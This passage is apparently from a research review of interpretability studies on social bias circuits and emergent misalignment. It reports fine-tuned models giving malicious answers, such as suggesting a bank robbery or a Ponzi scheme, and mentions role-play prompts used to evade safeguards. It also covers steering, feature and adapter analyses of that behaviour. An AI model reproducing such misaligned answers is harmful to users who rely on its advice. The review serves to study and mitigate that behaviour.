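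$$\Delta = \left|L(\text{whole model}) - L(\text{top } k \text{ edges})\right|.$$

A faithful circuit has a $\Delta$ close to zero. How close it must be depends on the value of $L$ when no edges are kept. Suppose the whole model scores 0.28, a circuit scores 0.11 and a model with every edge corrupted scores 0.10. The circuit then accounts for almost none of the bias, even though its score is 39% of the whole model's.

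### Nationality and gender

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) applied the method to GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. For nationality, they had the models complete prompts such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities, and used a sentiment classifier to label each of the ten most likely next words as positive or negative. For gender, they used 320 professions in sentences such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and counted male and female words. To corrupt the prompts, they substituted "Emirati", a nationality towards which they had seen no bias, or "broadcaster", the profession with the most gender-neutral predictions.

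They conclude that both biases are localised in a few edges. But they had to ablate the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large, to reduce the metric by 90%. If the percentages refer to all edges, 40% is about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. Ablating that many would probably disrupt most behaviours, and they do not compare the result with ablating random edges.

The nationality metric is also an imprecise measure of bias. It adds up the probabilities of positive words, so a model that described every nationality favourably would score highly without favouring any over the others. Llama-2's completions were positive on balance for 216 of the 224 nationalities.

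In a second experiment, Chandna and colleagues used far fewer edges (the top 400 in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2). They replaced the activations on these edges with corrupted ones and measured the bias again. They also tested the models on CoLA, a benchmark for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The table gives percentage changes.

| Prompt | GPT-2 Small: bias | CoLA | GPT-2 Large: bias | CoLA | Llama-2: bias | CoLA |
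|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Afghan people are so" | −35.9 | −22.6 | +8.9 | −3.1 | −9.2 | −2.1 |
| "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −30.4 | −18.1 | −71.3 | −4.7 | −35.4 | 0.0 |
| "The doctor did a mistake…" | −21.9 | −0.7 | −2.9 | −6.4 | −28.8 | −5.7 |
| "The doctor did a miracle…" | −19.9 | −2.6 | −1.2 | −10.0 | −25.0 | −7.1 |

The second row contains the best evidence for a specific circuit. Corrupting about 0.2% of Llama-2's edges reduced the bias score by a third without changing the model's scores on CoLA or a test of recognising names. Such results can be fragile. In GPT-2 Large, corrupting edges reduced bias by 71% when the prompt began with "As expected" but increased it by 9% without those words.

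The words "As expected" also changed which edges ranked highest. The lists of top-ranked edges for the two nationality prompts had very little overlap, whereas the two gender prompts shared many edges even though one describes a mistake and the other a miracle. The nationality and gender lists also hardly overlapped, and Chandna and colleagues infer that models handle different biases with separate, specialised circuits. The inference is weak, because the same reasoning would imply that nationality bias uses a different circuit when the prompt includes "As expected".

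### "Us" and "them" in four models

The most recent circuit study of social bias makes a stronger claim of localisation. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write more positively about "us" than about "them". They combined 165 identities with four templates to make 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They scored the next-word prediction as the total probability of clearly positive words minus that of clearly negative ones, using a list of English words rated for happiness.

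They tried two kinds of corrupted prompt, one replacing the identity with "abc" and the other replacing "we" with "they". The "abc" version usually gave a smaller $\Delta$, so they used it for the later experiments. Because "we" appears in both the clean prompt and its "abc" counterpart, the ranking favours edges that carry the identity over edges that distinguish "us" from "them".

The table compares the whole model with a circuit of the top 30 edges, using the main metric and the "abc" prompts.

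| | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We" prompts: whole model's score | 0.277 | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.233 |
| Gap to the 30-edge circuit | 0.168 | 0.214 | 0.142 | 0.150 |
| Gap as a share of the score | 61% | 86% | 81% | 64% |
| "They" prompts: whole model's score | 0.293 | 0.289 | 0.246 | 0.267 |
| Gap to the 30-edge circuit | 0.203 | 0.220 | 0.209 | 0.190 |
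| Gap as a share of the score | 69% | 76% | 85% | 71% |

If the bias score fell when Prama and colleagues cut the edges outside their sparse circuits, the circuits kept only 14% to 39% of it. That seems less than the "substantial portion" of the bias signal they say the circuits recover. Some of the score that was kept may not come from the circuits, because "Consider yourself abc. We are so" is also likely to be followed by positive words. They do not report the score with no edges kept, which would show how much the prompt contributes.

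The scores for the whole models are also puzzling. The paper defines its metric so that a higher score means a more positive next word, but all four models scored higher on "they" prompts than on "we" prompts, the reverse of the bias under study. The expected bias did appear when the models wrote 30 tokens instead of one. The text after "we" prompts had an average sentiment of 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 after "they" prompts. However, the researchers traced the circuits using the next-word score.

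Their main argument for localisation is a steep ablation curve, which plots the attribution score rather than the bias. When they removed the top 5% of edges, this score fell by at least 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3. Removing the edges with the highest scores is bound to remove much of the total, so the curve shows how unequal the scores are. When the researchers patched the top 5% of edges and measured the bias itself, it fell by 5.7% in GPT-2 Small and 35.5% in Llama-3.

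The patching experiment is better evidence because it includes a control. The next table gives the results for the top 1% of edges and for the control, an equal number of randomly chosen active edges. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

| | Fall in bias: top edges | Random edges | Fall in HellaSwag: top edges | Random edges | Rise in perplexity: top edges | Random edges |
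|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.24% | 1.62% | 7.00% | 5.45% | 440 | 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.76% | 5.69% | 23.68% | 28.95% | 2,020 | 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.41% | 6.27% | 64.23% | 65.57% | 6,256 | 8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.60% | 9.88% | 53.98% | 50.44% | 101,349 | 303,301 |

Patching the top-ranked edges reduced the bias two to four times as much as patching random edges, and raised perplexity less, so the ranking contains some information about the metric. But about two thirds or more of the bias remained in every model, and patching more edges hardly helped in the Llama models. In Llama-3, patching 1% of the edges reduced the bias by 35.6%, and patching 10% reduced it by 35.4%.

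The damage also makes the reductions hard to interpret. Quemy measured a perplexity of 29 for the intact GPT-2 Small, so a rise of hundreds or thousands means that a model can barely predict text. Such a model may put little probability on any positive or negative word, which alone would shrink its bias score. Prama and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

They also conclude that the bias pathways are "entangled" with general language ability. But in the control, replacing activations on random edges harmed performance on HellaSwag and CoLA about as much, and perplexity more, so it does not support a special connection. Replacing thousands of activations at once apparently breaks these models whichever edges one chooses. A gentler intervention might still separate the bias from other abilities.

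### How fine-tuning changes the edges

If a circuit stores a bias, fine-tuning that does not change the bias should leave most of the circuit intact. Chandna and colleagues found that fine-tuning their models on Shakespeare noticeably changed the top edges but not the nationality bias. Fine-tuning on favourable statements about every nationality also changed the top edges.

Prama's team compared the top 300 edges before and after fine-tuning. In GPT-2 Small, fine-tuning on Shakespeare preserved 88% to 92% of the edges, depending on whether the edges were ranked using "we" prompts, "they" prompts or both. In Llama-3, it preserved about half. In Llama-2, only 2% of the edges for "we" prompts remained, and in GPT-2 Large, only 10% of those for "they" prompts.

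Training designed to reduce the bias had equally uneven effects. In GPT-2 Small, it left 98% of the top edges in place, more than training on Shakespeare did. In Llama-3, none of the edges for "we" prompts survived, but 84% of those in the combined ranking did. The number of edges that changed is therefore a poor indicator of whether the training targeted the bias.

Before any fine-tuning, the rankings for "we" and "they" prompts shared 76% of their top edges in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Two random sets of 300 edges would share less than 1%. Prama and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the two kinds of prompt use more distinct pathways in the Llama models. To support this, they would also need to measure how much the ranking varies between two samples of the *same* kind of prompt. If two sets of "we" prompts shared only a third of their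 top edges in Llama-3, sampling variation alone would explain the 33% overlap between "we" and "they" prompts.

### Several circuits for one task

There is good reason to expect the circuit found for a bias to vary with the details of the prompts. In the indirect object task, a standard test of circuit methods, a model completes a sentence like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied edge attribution patching to GPT-2 Small on versions of this task that differed only in the names. The method found different circuits for different versions, and these overlapped less the more edges the researchers kept.

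The same researchers then searched deliberately for circuits that shared few edges. They trained an on-off switch for each edge to minimise a weighted sum of four penalties: for failing at the task, for using many edges, for leaving the rest of the model able to do the task, and for reusing edges from circuits already found. They set the switched-off edges to zero, which is stricter than giving them corrupted activations because a zeroed edge passes on no information.

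Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both circuits. The researchers describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

One possible reason so many circuits fit one task is that the contributions of edges add up. Suppose a model answers "she" whenever the evidence for it reaches 1, and 20 edges each contribute 0.1. Any ten of them are enough to produce "she", so 184,756 different ten-edge circuits work, and each shares no edges with the circuit made of the other ten. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, assuming that edges contribute approximately linearly and that the model's decision has some margin.

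In the example, more than one circuit qualifies because the standard is lenient. The full model's evidence adds up to 2, and a circuit that had to match that total would need all 20 edges. An experiment with Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, also suggests that a lenient standard lets circuits differ more. The least similar pair shared 34% of their combined edges when the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, but 6.4% when they only had to get the task right. A bias score is a single number, so different circuits could similarly match it.

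The circuits may also be less independent than the low overlap suggests. Removing the first circuit's edges from GPT-2 left nearly 93% of the second circuit in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. If the second circuit could do the task alone inside the working model, accuracy should have stayed high. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes. Removing only the first circuit's unshared edges would help to decide between these explanations.

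Other results suggest that the circuits share a core. The researchers deliberately made 20 circuits differ from one another, yet 11 edges appeared in all of them, whereas 20 random circuits would almost certainly have no edges in common. Those 11 edges alone were enough to classify over 90% of the sentences correctly. Three of them were enough for 86.7%: one from the input to the first MLP, one from that MLP to a head in a late layer, and one from that head to the output.

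But no single edge in this core was indispensable. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing edges one at a time would therefore have made all three look unimportant. When the researchers split the task by which of the two names was repeated, they also found circuits that avoided all three edges, but they could not find a good one that handled both sentence types.

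A bias dataset usually mixes many kinds of prompt, so a single circuit found on it may combine several mechanisms. Prama's prompts, for example, range from political parties to sports fans. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of mixing two tasks in GPT-2. A circuit found on the indirect object task alone had a faithfulness of 0.63 on that task and 0.24 on the other, on a scale where 1 means full recovery. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two reached 0.63 on both. Good faithfulness on the mixture would therefore not reveal that the prompts involved two separate tasks.

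How often a circuit has alternatives may also depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons that help models from three families answer questions requiring two facts, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. Many bias tests use questions that the text doesn't settle, such as the ambiguous ones in BBQ, so a model's answers to them may be especially likely to have several equally good explanations.

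### Stable components and specific neurons

Whether a circuit looks stable also depends on the size of its parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they built a separate circuit from the top 10% of units. The units were attention heads and whole MLPs in one version and individual MLP neurons in another.

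They measured reuse and the specificity gap. *Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit made up of units that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. The *specificity gap* is how much more accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. The table gives median reuse and the average gap for two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. Relevance patching replaces the slope with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from layer to layer.

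| | Heads and MLPs | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs were stable across examples, but ablating one task's circuit harmed the other tasks almost as much as its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Ablating a circuit of neurons harmed its own task far more than the others, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, SAE features gave results similar to those for neurons.

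Neither pattern held in every case. Ablating the heads and MLPs in the addition circuit that did not appear in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by only 25% on the other tasks. Ablating the shared neurons had no effect on accuracy on the indirect object task.

The circuits also depended on how the researchers scored the units. The two attribution methods produced component circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Differences between a gender circuit from one paper and a religion circuit from another might therefore come more from the methods than from the biases.

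Chandna's team found that the edge from the last MLP to the output ranked first for nationality in both GPT-2 models and for gender in GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. This fits Li and Subramani's results, although they did not study social bias. The edge carries part of nearly every prediction the model makes, so it can matter a great deal for a biased completion without containing anything specific to the bias.

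### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to produce D. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, with three samples of each.

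The circuits were found with ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time and restores any whose loss changes the output too much. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. Judging by the circuits' edges alone, the models seemed to have partly specialised circuits for rare and common words.

However, edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. When Makou and colleagues added these edges to the ones common to all bands, accuracy on the other bands improved by 81% to 97% as much as it did on the edges' own band. Most of these edges also failed to reappear when the researchers drew a new sample from the same band. When they copied activations from a run with rare words into a run with common words, or the reverse, the model's output nearly always followed the copied information. They call the apparent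 difference between the bands' circuits *phantom specialization*.

Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations had already shown that the rules relied on different components, and the tests correctly found separate circuits. As an example outside such artificial cases, they cite Mahaut and Franzon, who found that superficially similar repetition in language models can come from different internal computations.

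These results weaken the comparisons in both bias studies, which rely on lists of edges. Low overlap between the edges for nationality prompts with and without "As expected" does not establish that the model handles the prompts differently, nor does the model's loss of 98% of its top edges after reading Shakespeare establish that the mechanism has changed. Testing this would require running the circuit from one kind of prompt on the other and checking whether it still produces the bias, which neither study reports doing.

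Makou's team also compared keeping only the edges that the method selected with keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, as some studies do. For the edges common to all frequency bands, keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A few components can therefore look sufficient when much of the accuracy depends on connections outside the stated circuit. Steering an attention head, as in the sycophancy experiments, likewise affects every component that receives the head's output, so it does not isolate one edge.

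The study gives another possible reason for the poor results with 30 edges in Prama's experiment. Edge attribution patching scores each edge separately, so the top edges need not form connected paths from input to output. EAP-IG circuits as small as those from ACDC recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger Pythia models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. The large gaps in Prama's experiment show that these 30 edges do not explain the "us" and "them" bias, but a better search might find a small circuit that attribution patching missed.

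*All Circuits Lead to Rome* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which share an author, Jingcheng Niu, agree that one discovered circuit should not count as *the* circuit for a behaviour. But Chen, Jin and colleagues see competing mechanisms in a widely distributed computation, while Makou and colleagues see one computation that a search method can outline in many ways. The second view explains the copying results better, because the circuits there were interchangeable and overlapped heavily. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict, since in the largest model those edges kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Including every edge that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap to the full circuit in all but the smallest model.

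### Circuits that withstand changes to the prompts

One practical response to this instability is to keep the edges that most searches find. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives this approach a mathematical guarantee. The method deletes each prompt from a dataset with probability $p$, runs any circuit-finding method on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge is certified as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, such as 95%, and certified as irrelevant if it is absent from more than the same share. The procedure makes no decision about the other edges and leaves them out of the circuit.

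The guarantee follows from counting how often a change to the dataset would matter. Suppose someone alters $r$ of the prompts. A random deletion removes all $r$ altered prompts with probability $p^r$, and the search then runs on exactly the same data as before. The change can therefore lower an edge's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. An edge that started above $\tau$ keeps at least half the votes as long as

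$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, deleting 60% of prompts protects against one change, and deleting 99% protects against 59 changes. The calculation treats the vote shares as known, but the researchers estimate them from the 1,000 runs and state the result with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on GPT-2 Small with EAP-IG as the underlying method. The certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones but had 58% fewer edges on the indirect object task, 38% fewer on a harder version of it and 75% fewer on a task about comparing numbers. So many of the edges in an ordinary circuit seem to depend on the particular prompts. Because the procedure saved intermediate results, it needed only about 2.4 times as much computation as a single search.

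The guarantee would be modest for the existing bias datasets. Deleting 99% of the 224 nationality prompts would leave about two per run, too few for a reliable search. Researchers would have to delete fewer prompts, and the guarantee would then cover fewer changes. Adding "As expected" to every prompt changes all 224, far more than the guarantee would cover.

A stable edge may also not be specific to the bias. The edge from the last MLP to the output, for example, would probably pass certification easily because it matters for almost any prompt. To show that a certified edge is specific to a nationality bias, researchers would still have to patch it on prompts unrelated to nationality and find that little changes.

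## Competing explanations of emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad misbehaviour that results from training on bad answers in one narrow area. It counts as a learned bias because it is systematic and nobody intended it.

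Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. It too became broadly misaligned, although its only training signal was a score, with no bad answers to imitate.

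Most studies measure emergent misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions and having another language model grade its answers. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Questions, graders and thresholds vary between studies, so the rates below are comparable only within a study.

Researchers have applied nearly every kind of explanation in the previous sections to emergent misalignment, but they address two different questions. Features, directions and components are candidates for what carries the misbehaviour after training. Accounts based on overlapping features or the training loss aim to explain why narrow training produced broad misbehaviour.

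### Features that rise and features that fall

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training, using an SAE with 2.1 million features at a middle layer. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

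The strongest of the ten is active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and on prompts that try to evade a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them. The increase in the feature's activation after training separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice examples, or 75% of the code examples, were bad.

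The toxic persona feature does not explain everything. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire feature reduced its accuracy. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviour as any misaligned model. The steering effects may also look larger than they are, because the researchers selected the ten features by their effects on the same prompts.

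Harmful training also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) applies the same procedure to the 1,000 features that weakened most. The one that weakened most of all is normally active on explanatory, how-to text and at the point where the assistant's reply begins. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. But weakening many of these features in the original model caused little misalignment. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it.

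Which feature looks most important depends on how researchers search for it. A feature's activation can change a great deal without affecting the output, so *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) ranks features by their estimated contribution to the output, using gradients as SHIFT does. It compares these estimates between misaligned and acceptable answers from one model to the same prompts. This method identified more features that could steer misalignment than ranking by change in activation did.

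The top feature in their list, which they call "provocative", activates on emotionally charged political arguments. It also ranked first when they repeated the search on a model that inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs, a behaviour close to sycophancy. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. The feature therefore strongly affects both biases and is not specific to either.

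If harmful training mainly turns existing features up or down, it should be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. However, fast recovery can have a superficial cause. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw Qwen2.5-14B recover within about 40 examples of safe financial advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

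### Holding twenty features back during training

Steering changes a model after training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, instead restrained features while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was learning. They selected 20 features at layer 20 of 32, looking for ones that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then trained the model on

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+}\text{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{0}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{0} - z_k\big)^2\Big].$$

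Here $z_k$ is the current strength of feature $k$, and $z_k^0$ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model. The set $K^+$ contains the features that harmful training raises, and $K^-$ contains those it lowers. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the harmful direction.

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice raised misalignment from 0% to 40%. Misalignment reached 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. The researchers also reused the 20 features from the financial experiment when training on other kinds of bad data. A moderate penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six areas, and the largest reductions reached about 95%. It also raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and the models gave bad advice in the training area almost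 as often as before.

The evidence for these particular features is good. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment on prompts they had not used to select the features. Restraining random features, or features chosen only because they changed most, worked less well or not at all. But when the researchers continued training for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties.

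Misalignment returned during long training despite the restraint on the original 20 features, even when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20. Later layers therefore did not have to learn a way around the restraint. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers replaced the layer-20 activation for each generated token with the original model's, so the misaligned signal was already present by that layer. A second search at layer 20 found new features that could steer misalignment, and restraining both sets kept misalignment lower during long training. Misalignment thus arose mainly through the original 20 features in a short training run, but the model could learn to use others.

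### A direction that transfers between some models

A simpler explanation is that a single direction in the model's activations may produce the behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment. Some of the evidence comes from their 2025 experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, in which they computed the mean difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. When they added this difference to the original model's activations at a single middle layer, up to half of its answers became misaligned.

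They also removed such directions from misaligned models. The table compares their results with those of two later papers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used Olmo, and *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) used Qwen2.5-32B. The last two columns give the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model | Bad training data | Direction removed | Before | After |
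|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Medical advice | Its own | 11.3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sports advice | A medical model's | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Its own | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | An insecure-code model's | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Its own | 21.4 | 9.8 |

The medical direction worked on a sports model, but the insecure-code direction more than tripled misalignment in a medical one. That increase is hard to explain if both models use the same misalignment direction. Li and colleagues did not include a random direction in this comparison, so part of the increase could come from disturbing the model in any direction. Drake and Eberstadt did include one, and misalignment stayed near 22%. In their medical model, removing a direction from code training did not eliminate misalignment either.

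Li and colleagues think the format of the training data matters. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a mean cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code without changing its content gave a direction whose cosine with the original was only 0.46. Converting advice to code, or code to advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

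Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so two mean differences can have a high cosine just because both contain a lot of this common variation. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the space so that activations varied about equally in every direction. The cosine between the financial and sports directions then fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest remaining similarity between two datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for separate training runs on the same code data. They conclude that misalignment occupies a partly shared subspace, not one universal direction. Li and colleagues found the code and medical advice directions to be nearly perpendicular in Olmo, so the pattern seems to vary with the model or the method.

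### What a cosine of 0.04 leaves open

The 2025 experiments on Qwen2.5-14B contain a result that limits what any of these cosines can prove. The team produced emergent misalignment with a very small version of LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a compact addition to them. A *rank-1 adapter* on a weight matrix $W$ has only two trained vectors, $a$ and $b$:

$$W'x = Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b .$$

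The adapter adds the same vector $b$ to the residual stream for every token and varies only its strength. Adding either $b$ or the mean-difference direction from the same layer produced misalignment, but the cosine similarity between them was only 0.04. They should be more similar if one direction carries misalignment.

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, so removing the mean-difference direction from $b$ reduces its squared length by about 0.16%, yet this reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing that direction from the residual stream at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%, and removing it at every layer reduced it by 98%. The small component that the vectors share therefore accounts for some of the effect, perhaps because the rest of each vector is mostly irrelevant to misalignment.

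Steering with each of the two vectors separately also changed later activations in similar ways, with a cosine of 0.42 between the changes, well above the level for random vectors. Later layers are nonlinear and can turn different inputs into similar outputs, so nearly perpendicular directions can belong to one mechanism. The low cosines between the code and advice directions therefore do not prove that these datasets produce separate mechanisms. The removal experiments are better evidence of a difference.

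The same objection applies to Hunter, who compared six steering vectors from misaligned Llama-3.1-8B models in a 2025 draft. The vectors fell into three groups: medical advice, financial and sports advice, and a third group from models trained on profanity or malicious answers. The average vectors of the medical and third groups were 100 degrees apart, and Hunter infers that the groups represent independent mechanisms. But vectors from the third group were 57% to 64% effective at steering the models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, while vectors from those models were only 12% to 15% effective at steering the third group. The angles do not predict this success, and they cannot explain the asymmetry because the angle between two vectors is the same in both directions.

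### Small adapters and shared attention heads

Rank-1 adapters also let researchers test whether a few components are responsible for the behaviour. The Qwen2.5-14B study trained a model on bad medical advice with adapters in the MLPs of only nine layers. It then used the strength of each adapter, $a \cdot x$, to classify answers as medical or not and misaligned or not. Two adapters stood out for medical misalignment and six for misalignment in general. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this division, so the training had produced some components specific to medical misalignment as well as general ones.

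The strengths were fairly weak signals, since the best classifier in the first analysis was right 69% of the time. The researchers also chose the small number of components by letting training change the model only through those nine adapters. The experiment shows that changes to a few components are enough to cause emergent misalignment, but not where in the model it would arise if training were unrestricted.

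Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, changing attention and MLP weights throughout the model. For each version, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards that version's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. By chance, three sets of five from the model's 368 heads would almost never share even one.

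They then restored the top five heads in each model to their original outputs while the model generated answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. For the control, they restored ten random sets of heads from the same layers and averaged the results.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
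| Random heads restored | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

Answers did not become less coherent, so the top heads matter more than random ones, although the test used only nine prompts. In the medical model, more than half of the misalignment remained. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When the researchers moved these heads' outputs from one model to another, the outputs restored on average 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

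This does not show that the misalignment begins in those heads, because they read activations that earlier layers have already changed and may only pass on a signal from those layers. Li and Subramani also found that circuits for unrelated tasks often share attention heads, so a head's recurrence alone does not show that it is specific to misalignment. But in Haseeb and Tahir's one check of specificity, restoring the five medical heads in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice hardly changed the model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers.

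### Spillover between neighbouring features

None of these candidates explains why wrong medical advice should strengthen a toxic character. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that it happens because features overlap. Suppose training pushes an activation $h$ by an amount $\alpha$ along the unit direction $d_i$ of a feature for insecure code:

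$$\Delta h \approx \alpha\,d_i .$$

The strength of another feature, with unit direction $d_j$, then changes by

$$\Delta f_j \approx d_j \cdot \Delta h = \alpha\,(d_j \cdot d_i) = \alpha\cos\theta_{ij} .$$

If training pushes the model by 2 along the insecure-code feature, it also adds 0.8 (2 × 0.4) to a toxic feature whose cosine with that feature is 0.4, and nothing to a perpendicular one. Interference between two active features follows the same arithmetic, but here training causes the change. Minegishi and colleagues call this effect *gradient spillover*.

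The derivation assumes that training pushes along one feature and that the same direction is used to write and read each feature. It also doesn't explain why training on insecure code, which strengthens the code feature on programming requests, leads to misaligned answers to prompts such as "What is your wish?" The researchers partly fill this gap by measuring Gemma-2-2B's activations on the test questions during training. These activations became more similar to both the insecure-code features and the toxic ones as misaligned answers became more frequent.

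To test whether the features are close enough for spillover, the researchers selected the 100 SAE features most strongly associated with each of insecure code, secure code and toxic text. For each type of code, they averaged the highest cosines between its features and the toxic ones. The table shows these averages and the number of misaligned answers after training on each type of code.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
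|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with toxic features: secure code | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
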